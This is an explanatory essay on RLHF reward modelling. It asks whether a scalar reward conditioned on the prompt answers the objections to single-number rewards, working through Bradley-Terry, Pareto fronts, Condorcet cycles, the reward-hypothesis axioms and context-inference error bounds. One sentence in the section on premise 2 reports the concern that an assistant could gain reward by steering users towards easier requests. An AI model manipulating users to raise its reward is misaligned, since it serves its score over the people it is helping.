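# Whether a reward conditioned on the prompt answers the objections to a single scalar reward

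## Scalar rewards and the objections made to them

A scalar reward is a single number that a training procedure assigns to an output and then tries to raise. Developers use scalar rewards to turn language models that only continue text into assistants whose answers people find useful. The number has to reflect everything that makes one answer better than another: accuracy, tone, length, safety, and fit to the person asking. Critics say that no single number can do this. Defenders often reply that the number depends on the prompt as well as the response, so each prompt can have its own rule for ranking responses.

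### From comparisons to a number

Scalar rewards usually come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model by sampling responses and scoring them with the reward model. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Lambert also lists fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the result. Developers use RLHF for qualities that are hard to check, above all style and the subtler human preferences.

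The difficulty appears when someone asks a chatbot what a biopsy result of "ductal carcinoma in situ, intermediate grade" means. Answer A is dense and technical, covering the grading criteria, the receptor tests and the evidence on surgery and radiotherapy. In answer B, the chatbot explains plainly and gently that there are abnormal cells in a milk duct but they have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and it suggests questions for the next appointment. A doctor would probably want A, while most patients would want B, at least at first, and the person asking often does not say who they are.

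To train a reward model, developers show people several responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, which they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time (nine responses yield 36 pairs), and the reward model's training data covered some 33,000 prompts. Labellers had to infer from each prompt what its writer wanted, and skip it if the task was very unclear. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They usually had not written the prompts themselves, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller's reading could differ from what the user meant.

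The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into numbers. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between two unobserved rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as follows, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

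Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If four labellers in five prefer B to A for the anonymous biopsy question, the best fit makes B's reward higher than A's by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Training fits the function $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs.

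The comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 100 to every reward leaves each predicted choice the same, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores to make the human-written example answers average zero. Labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, so the data also can't reveal a prompt offset, which is a constant added to the rewards of all responses to one prompt.

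The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues describe a simple version that represents the prompt and response together as a long list of features (4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 12,288 for GPT-3) and then takes a weighted sum. The model therefore has plenty of room to represent the many qualities that make an answer good, and it combines them into one number only at the last step.

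The language model then trains against that number. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning it is a policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, a probability for each response given the prompt. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage, and $\tau$ sets how much the drift costs. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Without the penalty a policy can wander off to odd responses that the reward model happens to overrate.

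At the optimum for a single prompt, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. Suppose the reference model was equally likely to give A or B, and B's reward is higher by 1.39. The trained model then gives B about 4 times as often as A if $\tau = 1$, and about 16 times as often if $\tau = 0.5$. In practice, developers move towards this optimum by policy gradient, which samples responses and raises or lowers the probability of each according to its advantage, roughly its reward minus a baseline.

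When good qualities conflict, someone has to decide which of them the scalar reward favours. Ouyang and colleagues faced this problem when users asked for something potentially harmful. Their labellers put helpfulness first during training, so the reward model learned from that priority. In the final evaluations, the labellers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues say is what they really cared about.

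### The dispute over one number

The best-known argument about scalar rewards started outside language models. In *Reward is Enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) proposed that intelligence and its related abilities can be understood as helping an agent maximise a scalar reward in its environment. In their example, an agent receives +1 for each round pebble it collects, and to get more pebbles it might learn to navigate, use tools, persuade people to help and even build a company. For agents with several aims, they argued that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and that methods built for several objectives are specialised solutions that do not usually generalise.

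In their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021; journal version 2022) argue that weighted combinations do not suffice. They favour a vector reward, which gives one number for each criterion. They argue that the vector, rather than the scalar, is the more general form, because a scalar is a vector of length one, so a method that handles vectors also handles scalars, but not vice versa. In a shorter companion piece, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, three of them, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, recall that after a talk they gave in 2015, Sutton told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". They also thought the pebble collector was uncomfortably similar to the paperclip maximiser, the thought experiment in which a powerful machine with one simple goal consumes everything in reach.

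The two sides are closer than they may seem, because the agent that Vamplew and colleagues recommend also ends up with one number. It receives the separate scores and applies a utility function to them to choose what to do. Any rule that turns several scores into one, such as a weighted sum or a minimum, is a scalarisation. The two sides disagree about whether this should happen before the agent learns, so that it sees only the total, or inside the agent, where the separate scores are still available. Vamplew and colleagues admit that keeping the scores separate has drawbacks. Learning from vectors generally takes more computation, especially as the number of criteria grows, and the algorithms were less polished because multi-objective work made up, by their estimate, less than 1% of research on reinforcement learning.

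Both sides had in mind agents that act over many steps in a changing environment. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is a simpler case, and some of the objections have to be restated before they apply to it.

### Six objections

Critics tend to present their complaints together. They are separate claims, and an answer to one may leave another untouched.

1. One standard has to serve every context. If a reward always weighs detail against plainness in the same way, it favours the same biopsy answer whoever is asking. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to "acontextual" rewards on these grounds: they imply that ideal behaviour in one context is ideal in others.

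2. Weighted sums can miss good compromises. Score each biopsy answer from 0 to 10 for detail and for plainness. Let A get 9 and 1, let B get 1 and 9, and add an answer C, fairly detailed and fairly plain, which gets 4 and 4. Whatever weights one chooses (so long as they add up to 1), either A or B totals at least 5, while C always totals 4. C can never win, although neither rival beats it on both counts. Vamplew and colleagues make the point in terms of the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot improve on one criterion without losing on another: where the front curves inwards, no linear weighting favours the options that lie there. Taking the lower of the two scores would select C, but a non-linear rule like this one raises a further question about averages. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time averages 5 on each criterion, which beats C if the rule applies to the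 averages, and loses badly if it applies to each answer on its own. An agent that sees only ready-made totals can pursue only the second aim.

3. Some values do not share a scale. Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good either. A scalar has no way to express this, since one number is higher than another, lower, or the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the case of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They also cite experiments in which people's preferences really did have such gaps. A related difficulty concerns strict priorities, such as "honesty first, and kindness only to choose between equally honest answers". That rule does rank every pair, but Vamplew and colleagues point out that a scalar cannot represent this kind of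 ordering (the trouble arises when the qualities vary continuously).

4. A total hides the reasons for it. An answer may score 5 because it is accurate but cold, or because it is kind but vague, and the 5 looks the same. The Bradley-Terry model loses information in a similar way: a reward difference of zero fits labellers who are all indifferent between A and B, and it fits equally well a group in which half firmly want A and half firmly want B. Vamplew and colleagues are mostly concerned with explanations. A robot with separate scores could tell its user that going left cost a few seconds and halved the risk of hitting someone. A robot that has only ever seen totals could not extract this from them.

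5. Sparse signals make learning slow. Suppose an agent has to do as well as possible on one objective while keeping another above a threshold. The second may pass the threshold and later fall below it, so the true score is unknown until the task ends, and a scalar agent gets zero at every step before that. If chance plays a part in the environment, the agent also needs a running tally of each objective in order to act well, and at that point, Vamplew and colleagues argue, it might as well learn from the tallies directly. InstructGPT's training had something of the same shape. The reward model scored only the finished response, although the penalty for drift applied at every token.

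6. An agent that learns from totals cannot adapt quickly when priorities change. It has learned about one trade-off, and a different one means learning a new policy from fresh rewards, even if some of its knowledge of the environment carries over. An agent with separate scores can work out good policies for many trade-offs in advance and switch when needed. Vamplew and colleagues think this matters because human values move, sometimes fast; their examples are climate change, animal rights and public health. For the biopsy question, the change might be a hospital deciding that gentleness should count for more than it used to.

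### Two questions that are easy to run together

People often use "scalar reward" to mean "one fixed standard for everything", which confuses much of the argument. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish two aspects of a reward. The first is whether it is scalar, meaning that all the values involved can go on one scale. The second, which they call "often underappreciated", is whether it is contextual, meaning that it represents judgements about a particular kind of situation rather than somebody's overall preferences. A reward can be scalar, contextual, both or neither.

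| | Same standard in every context | Standard depends on the context |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | One score per answer, with fixed weights on detail and plainness. If A wins for the doctor, it wins for the patient too. | One score per answer, but A scores higher when a doctor asks and B scores higher when a patient asks. |
| Vector | Separate scores for detail and plainness, and one fixed rule for trading them off. | Separate scores for detail and plainness, and a trade-off that leans towards detail for a doctor and towards plainness for a patient. |

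The prompt-conditioned reward $r(x,y)$ of the usual defence belongs in the top right cell. The test for that cell is whether the ranking of A and B changes when the person asking changes. Including $x$ in the formula is not enough, because a reward model that prefers the more technical answer to every question also needs the prompt to identify the question, yet it applies one standard throughout.

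The bottom right cell also has advocates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a design that scores each value with a separate reward model, then combines the scores using weights that depend on the context. The user could set the context by picking a mode or using a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. After the weighting, training still uses a single number, so the two cells on the right are more alike than they appear in the table.

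Of the six objections, the first is about context. The next four are about the single number, and would apply even if the context never changed. The last concerns both, because a change of priorities is a change of context that happens over time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a contextual scalar reward can be appropriate for fairly narrow decisions, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, as long as they involve no sharp practical or moral dilemma. In such decisions, people are generally willing to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort and settle on an answer.

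## The argument that conditioning on the prompt removes the problem

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a concession for groceries and trips, and defenders of scalar rewards extend it to every prompt. The numbered version here is a reconstruction of the defenders' argument. Several papers make parts of this argument, but none makes all of it.

1. A reward model's input includes the prompt as well as the response.
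2. For each prompt there is a complete and consistent ranking of the possible responses. "Complete" means that of any two responses, one is better or they are equally good. "Consistent" means that the ranking never runs in a circle.
3. A flexible enough function of prompt and response can hold a different ranking for each prompt.
4. So using a single number does not force one standard on all prompts.
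5. What remains is to learn the context-to-standard mapping, the function that takes a prompt and its setting to the standard that should apply.

*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) defines the score $r(x,y)$ so that, for a given prompt, raters are more likely to prefer the response with the higher score. It adds that a useful score requires a semantic understanding of the prompt. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observe that the better response to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. They argue that if a model can predict preferences accurately once it has the context, modelling preferences largely reduces to inferring the context. This argument is close to statement 5, but they use it to justify collecting data about context, not to defend scalar rewards.

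The closest support for premise 2 is the same concession by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. They reject the wider conclusion, partly because an assistant that collects reward over a long conversation could get more of it by steering its user towards easier requests. Some developers already build systems that follow the argument's pattern. The reward model in *CARE-RL* (2026) first sets a standard for judging responses to a given prompt, then uses it to score every response between 0 and 1.

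### How the prompt changes the ranking

*Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the usual reward model as receiving the prompt and the response as one sequence of text. Processing the two together lets the prompt alter how much each quality of the response counts, which it must do to change the ranking. If a model instead computed some features from the prompt $x$ and others from the response $y$, then took a weighted sum of them all, its score would have the form $a(x) + s(y)$. Here $a(x)$ is a prompt offset, the same for every response to that prompt, so the ranking would depend only on $s(y)$.

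The biopsy question shows the difference, with A as the technical answer and B as the plain one:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt says a doctor is asking | 2 | 1 |
| The prompt says a patient is asking | 1 | 2 |

A prompt-conditioned reward $r(x,y)$ can assign a different number to each of the four prompt-response pairs. A score $s(y)$ that ignores the prompt assigns only one number to A and one to B. Suiting the doctor requires $s(A) > s(B)$ and suiting the patient requires $s(B) > s(A)$, so no such score can suit both.

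*RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models handle varied preferences, has a larger version of this table. It starts with four responses to one prompt, each in a different style. A language model then writes new prompts, each meant to favour a different response without naming its style. A score that ignored the prompt would pick the same response every time and be right for one prompt in four.

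The rows of the biopsy table are easy to tell apart because the prompts say who is asking. If a doctor and a patient send exactly the same words, $x$ is the same for both and the reward gives them one ranking. Pitis and colleagues treat a prompt as a partial description of what the user intends, and define its ideal score as an average over the contexts it might have come from:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, u\big((x,z),y\big)$$

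Here $z$ is a possible context, such as "the user is a doctor", and $p(z \mid x)$ is its probability given the prompt. The average puts the responses in a definite order even when the prompt doesn't say who the user is, so premise 2 can hold for ambiguous prompts. But a doctor who sends such a prompt may still get the answer that suits a patient.

### From a ranking to a reward

Premise 3 has a short proof. A language model builds responses from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers limit their length. With 50,000 tokens and a limit of 500, the number of possible responses has about 2,350 digits, but it is finite. Given a complete and consistent ranking for prompt $x$, let the reward of a response be the number of responses that rank strictly below it:

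$$r(x,y) = \big|\{\,y' : y \succ_x y'\,\}\big|$$

Suppose $y$ ranks above $z$. Then $z$ and everything below it rank below $y$, so the reward of $y$ is higher by at least 1. If $y$ and $z$ are equally good, the same responses lie below both and the rewards are equal. The rewards therefore reproduce the ranking exactly. One can repeat this for every prompt, and the ranking for one prompt does not restrict the ranking for another.

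The same proof answers Vamplew and colleagues' objection about strict priorities, at least when the qualities are graded in whole numbers. If graders mark honesty and kindness from 0 to 10 and honesty comes first, a reward of 11 times the honesty grade plus the kindness grade preserves that priority, because one extra point of honesty outweighs any possible difference in kindness.

The proof needs premise 2 because scores always put responses in a complete order without cycles. Preferences that lack such an order do not fit any scalar reward, however much context the prompt contains. Preferences can lack it because two responses are incomparable or because a group disagrees. Suppose three doctors rank answers A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three doctors prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to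 A. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, even though each doctor's own ranking is consistent.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that majority preferences fit a reward model if and only if they contain no such cycle. They also show that if three or more labellers draw their rankings at random from a distribution of a standard kind, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Real labellers do not rank at random, and a cycle among a few bad answers would do little harm. The result also assumes that the standard is a majority vote. If the three doctors graded the answers and averaged their grades, or if their hospital wrote a rule for them, there would be no cycle. Defenders of premise 2 can avoid the theorem this way, but then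 they must say whose standard it is and how it settles disagreements.

### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking of responses does not determine how often the trained model gives each one. When training penalizes drift from the reference model, those frequencies depend on the gaps between the rewards. Suppose three responses were equally likely before training, and the strength of the penalty, $\tau$, is 1. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, their new probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. With rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, the ranking is the same, but the probabilities are 49%, 44% and 7%. The gaps stop mattering only as $\tau$ shrinks towards zero, when the policy settles on the best response.

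When the prompt is ambiguous, rankings also aren't enough to determine which answer is better on average. Suppose one in five people who ask the anonymous biopsy question are doctors, who prefer A, and the rest are patients, who prefer B. If a doctor gains as much from A over B as a patient gains from B over A, B is better on average. If the rankings stay the same but the doctor gains 5 points from A while the patient gains only 1 from B, A is better on average, by $0.2 \times 5 - 0.8 \times 1 = 0.2$.

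The argument therefore needs rewards whose differences are meaningful. In the Bradley-Terry model they are meaningful in one sense, because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, they predict people's choices between pairs. But the model fits only if those choices meet a stricter condition than a ranking requires. If 80% of labellers prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the odds are 4 to 1 each time, so the model must predict odds of 16 to 1 for A over C, or about 94%. Real labellers could easily choose A over C less often than that without having circular preferences.

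The differences also measure how much labellers agree, not how much the preference matters. If every labeller prefers an answer with a typo corrected, the best-fitting difference grows without limit. If 60% prefer an answer that mentions a serious risk and 40% find it too alarming, the difference is only about 0.41.

### Weighted sums and other totals

According to Statement 4, a single number does not force one standard on all prompts. The objection that weighted sums miss some good compromises, whatever the weights, seems to challenge this. Take three responses to one prompt, with scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two criteria. As with the three biopsy answers earlier, no weighted sum ranks the balanced response first, because one of the other two always totals at least 0.5. Ranking each response by the lower of its two scores does put the balanced one first.

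The minimum is also a scalar, so the objection applies to linear scalarisation, in which the total is a weighted sum, and not to scalar rewards in general. Conditioning the weights on the prompt does not help, because for any single prompt the weights are still some pair $w$ and $1-w$, and the balanced response still loses. This problem affects designs that score each value separately and then add the scores using context-dependent weights. A reward model that produces $r(x,y)$ directly from the text can learn to prefer the balanced response if the people who compared the responses preferred it.

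*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the failure with geometry. On a plot of the responses with one criterion on each axis, fixed weights correspond to a straight line at a fixed angle, which slides in from the high scores until it touches a response. The balanced response lies on the lower-scoring side of the line that joins the other two, so the sliding line always reaches one of them first.

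Another rule, the weighted Tchebycheff method, measures how far each response falls short of an ideal score on each criterion, multiplies each shortfall by that criterion's weight, and picks the response whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. If the ideal is (1, 1), the balanced response wins when the weight on the first criterion is between about 0.36 and 0.64, and one of the specialists wins outside that range, so the weights can select any of the three.

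It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses the Tchebycheff method to improve harnesses, the software around a language model that supplies its tools and instructions. The paper notes that the method has an advantage over weighted sums only when the criteria conflict. On one benchmark, two harnesses offered different trade-offs early in the search, but by the end a single harness was best on both criteria.

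Lu and colleagues instead adjusted the reward during training. They rewarded a model for accuracy, brevity and clarity on maths problems, and increased the reward whenever training found a new trade-off that no earlier version of the model had beaten. They tested this method with three training algorithms and three sets of weights, and it beat fixed weights on all three criteria in four of the nine combinations. Every update still used a single number. Some of the gain may not come from finding compromises that fixed weights miss, since they also found that the model learned some criteria faster than others, which makes fixed weights inefficient.

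### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

A ranking of single responses is a modest thing to represent. Reinforcement learning has a more ambitious claim, the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. It holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of what an agent observes and does, and over gambles between histories. They require five things of these preferences:

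- Completeness: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good. Having no view is not allowed.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
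- Temporal indifference: adding the same step to the front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. The factor lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a discount on the future.

The first four are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for rational choice under risk. Bowling and colleagues added the last, and proved that preferences satisfy all five if and only if some reward for each separate step, together with a discount, gives the same ordering. The utility of a step $t$ followed by a history $h$ is then

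$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

If the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it, the first four axioms are enough. The reward is the change in utility that the step produces. Bowling and colleagues note that this requires remembering the complete history, which may be beyond any real agent. For a chatbot that answers one question, the history is the prompt and the response, and the reward model takes both as input.

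These four axioms also give meaning to the differences between rewards. If someone thinks that answer C is exactly as good as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of D, then C's reward lies 70% of the way from D's to A's. But labellers only choose between two responses, and the axioms give no reason to expect those choices to produce the same scale.

Strict priorities show what goes wrong without continuity. On the honesty-first scale, an answer with 10 for both honesty and kindness scores 120, one with 10 for honesty and 0 for kindness scores 110, and one with 9 for honesty and 10 for kindness scores 109. The scale ranks these answers correctly, but it treats a gamble with a 1 in 11 chance of the answer scoring 120 and a 10 in 11 chance of the answer scoring 109 as equal to a certain 110. Someone who will not trade any average honesty for kindness would refuse that gamble. Multiplying honesty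 by 1,000 instead of 11 reduces the acceptable chance of the less honest answer to 1%, but no multiplier reduces it to zero. A policy faces such gambles when the drift penalty keeps it spread over several answers, though not if it always gives the best answer.

Independence also rules out limits on averages, which are a common kind of goal. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful chatbot that makes serious errors in at most 1% of its answers. Chatbot P has a helpfulness of 9 and errs 1.5% of the time, while Q has a helpfulness of 5 and errs 0.5% of the time. The developer prefers Q, because P exceeds the limit. Suppose the developer then sends a random half of all questions to a third chatbot that never errs. The total error rate is now 0.75% with P and 0.25% with Q, so both combinations meet the limit, and the developer prefers the one with P because it is more helpful. No scalar reward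 can produce this reversal. A ban that applies to every single answer doesn't conflict with independence, since the ranking can put offending answers at the bottom.

Bowling and colleagues accept that vector rewards can express goals that scalar rewards cannot, but point out that such goals break at least one axiom. The dispute is then about whether the axioms are reasonable. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, say that anyone who writes down a scalar reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. Their main worry is completeness, which leaves no room for incomparable values. They also cite a remark by the philosopher Ruth Chang that helps the case for conditioning on the prompt. She says that a stick cannot be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. A prompt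 can specify the respect. For example, "Explain this to my oncologist" settles a comparison between A and B that the bare question leaves open, though users sometimes ask for two things at once, which leaves the comparison unsettled.

### One response, scored once

Many of the known limits of scalar rewards concern agents that act over time, so they do not apply when a model writes one response and receives one score. *The mechanics of reward models in rlhf*, a research paper reposted on HackerNoon, describes this setting as a contextual bandit, in which the model receives a prompt, makes a single choice and gets a reward.

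The argument is clearest for the objection about memory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a reward for each separate step cannot easily express a goal such as keeping a promise, because the record may no longer include the promise by the time the agent breaks it. When a reward model scores a finished response, its input includes both a promise made in the first sentence and a breach in the last.

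Goals in which one choice depends on another also become easy to express. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that has to take different actions in two states, where it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. No reward for separate steps can express this goal. A similar goal in writing is "use British or American spelling, but use the same one throughout". Scoring words one at a time cannot enforce it, but a score for the whole response can rank every mixed version below both consistent ones. Some attitudes to risk are also a problem for step-by-step rewards, because the best next action depends on how lucky the agent has been so far. This problem doesn't arise for a chatbot writing one answer, because it has no earlier winnings or losses to take into account.

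A reward this expressive may be hard to optimise. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying a goal and found none that was both highly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They suspect that the most expressive ones, such as an arbitrary function from whole histories to numbers, are intractable in general. A reward for a whole response is such a function, so developers can use it to express almost any ranking of responses, but they have no guarantee that training will find the highest-ranked one.

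Choices again depend on each other when the goal covers several prompts. Suppose a hospital would accept either of two ways of stating the chance of recurrence, provided its chatbot gives the doctor and the patient the same one. A reward $r(x,y)$ scores one response to one prompt, so it cannot express that goal unless the other answer is part of the prompt. Premise 2 implicitly assumes that the ranking of responses to one prompt doesn't depend on the responses to others. That assumption is also harder to defend in conversations with several turns, because an early answer changes what the user asks next.

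### The triviality objection

The representation proof is suspiciously easy because it works for any behaviour. A chatbot that answers every biopsy question with a soup recipe perfectly maximises a reward that gives 1 to that recipe and 0 to everything else. We therefore learn nothing about how to build a good chatbot from the fact that it maximises some prompt-conditioned reward.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this objection to utility functions in general. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, they may like apples more, or they may have a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to every other. We can't rule out the second explanation from the purchases alone unless we restrict which utility functions are allowed. Even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function. Vamplew and colleagues make the related point that describing a squirrel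 as maximising a reward called "survival" does not help anyone construct a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel.

In practice, the lack of restrictions means that comparisons for some prompts give no information about others. Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways without ties, so ten prompts allow $24^{10}$ combinations, about 63 trillion. Even after comparisons settle the rankings for nine of the prompts, all 24 remain possible for the tenth. A reward model can generalise only because its structure and training make it more likely to learn some mappings than others, and those tendencies could be wrong.

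Defenders can reply that critics who raise the triviality objection concede the defenders' conclusion. Critics first said that a single number could not represent different standards for different prompts. They now say that it can represent any standard, and they cannot make both complaints. The remaining question, given in statement 5, is how to find the right standard. The triviality objection also applies to vector rewards, because a vector with an unrestricted rule for combining its parts can fit any behaviour.

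The reply works against anyone who thought that the number itself was the obstacle. It does not show that the remaining problem is any smaller than the original one. Pitis and colleagues give a way to see this. For a user whose true context is $c$, let $\Delta_c$ be the correct difference in reward between two responses and $\hat\Delta_c$ the difference that the model would predict if it had that context. If the model guesses context $\hat c$ instead, its total error obeys

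$$\big|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big| \;\le\; \big|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c\big| + \big|\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big|$$

The first term on the right is the error that would remain with the right context, and the second is the error from inferring the wrong context. Suppose a doctor asks the anonymous question, and A's reward should exceed B's by 2. The model would have predicted a difference of 1.5 for a doctor, but it misidentifies the user as a patient and predicts −2. The total error is 4, of which 0.5 would remain with the right context and 3.5 comes from the misidentification.

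The difficulty is split between inferring the context and predicting preferences given it, and the split depends on what counts as context. With no context, all the difficulty lies in predicting preferences from the prompt. If the context is the sentence "The preferred response is B", prediction is trivial, but finding the context is as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues expect a useful middle ground, where one piece of context, such as the fact that the user is a doctor, settles many comparisons. If this middle ground exists, separating the context from the standard makes learning easier. The representation proof cannot support that claim, which is about people and data.

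### The premises that remain open

Premise 1 is true by design, but it covers only what the prompt contains. Evidence is needed to determine whether the wording of an anonymous question contains enough information about the person asking.

Premise 2 is the most open to objection. It fails when values are incomparable, when majority preferences form a cycle, and when the right answer to one prompt depends on the answer to another. Training also requires more than the premise provides, because the size of the differences in reward between answers determines how often a model gives its second-best answers and which answer it favors when the prompt is ambiguous.

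The proof of premise 3 applies to a table with an entry for every prompt and response. No developer can fill in such a table, so in practice the premise has to hold for a network of limited size that has learned from comparisons on some thousands of prompts. Statement 5 is also doubtful, because training could go wrong in how it turns rewards into updates even if the reward model ranked the responses to every prompt correctly.

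## Inferring the standard from the prompt

Given Statement 5, the remaining task is to learn which standard each prompt calls for. The error bound in the previous section assumed that the user had one definite context. Pitis and colleagues also derive a general version of the bound for prompts that could come from several contexts.

### Two sources of error

As before, $\Delta_z$ is the true difference in reward between two responses in context $z$, and $\hat\Delta_z$ is the model's prediction of it. Let $\hat p(z \mid x)$ be the model's estimate of $p(z \mid x)$, the probability of context $z$ given prompt $x$. The correct difference for the prompt is the average over contexts, $\Delta = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\Delta_z$, although ordinary training on pooled votes does not compute that average. Pitis and colleagues treat the model's prediction for the prompt as the same average taken over its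 own estimates, $\hat\Delta = \sum_z \hat p(z \mid x)\,\hat\Delta_z$. A real reward model may contain no explicit $\hat p$, so this formula is a way to analyse the model's errors.

The error is $\Delta - \hat\Delta$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\hat\Delta_z$ splits it in two:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\big(\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big) + \sum_z \hat\Delta_z\big(p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)\big)$$

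The size of a sum is never more than the total size of its terms, so

$$\big|\Delta - \hat\Delta\big| \;\le\; \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\big|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big| + \sum_z \big|\hat\Delta_z\big|\,\big|p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)\big|$$

The first sum on the right-hand side is the model's error given the correct context, averaged over contexts. The second is the error in inferring the context, which is weighted more heavily where the model predicts a strong preference.

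Suppose the anonymous biopsy question comes from a doctor with probability 0.3 and a patient with probability 0.7. The technical answer A beats the plain answer B by 2 for a doctor and loses to it by 1 for a patient. The true difference is $0.3 \times 2 - 0.7 \times 1 = -0.1$, so B is slightly better. A model that scores both cases perfectly but puts the probability of a doctor at 0.5 predicts a difference of $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = +0.5$, so inference error alone makes it rank A higher. The first sum in the bound is zero and the second is $2 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.2 = 0.6$, which is exactly the distance from −0.1 to +0.5.

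A much smaller error would also have put A ahead. The answers tie when the probability of a doctor is one third, so an estimate of 0.34 is enough. An estimate of 0.1 gives a prediction of −0.7, which is also off by 0.6 but leaves B ahead. The bound therefore limits the size of an error but can't be used to tell whether the ranking changes. It can also be too pessimistic. If doctors and patients preferred B by the same amount, a wrong guess about who was asking would do no harm, but the second sum would still include it.

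Errors can also cancel. Suppose the model gives a 0.5 probability that the user is a doctor and underestimates how much doctors prefer A, at 0.8 instead of 2. It then correctly predicts −0.1 for the anonymous question, but it would understate A's lead by more than half if the user mentioned being a doctor. Developers therefore can't tell from accuracy on ambiguous prompts which of the two parts a model has learned, and they need tests that supply the context.

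### When the prompt supplies the context

In 2024, Pitis and colleagues built the Reasonable Preference Reversal dataset, which tests whether a model uses context when it judges responses. Each item has a prompt, two responses, and two contexts that favour different responses. One prompt is for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response covers vitamin C and the history of Hawaiian pizza, and the second covers what the topping does for restaurants' sales. The first fits a context that calls for nutritional facts and historical data, and the second fits one that calls for the economic impact on the food industry. A model that ignores the context prefers the same response both times, so it scores 50%.

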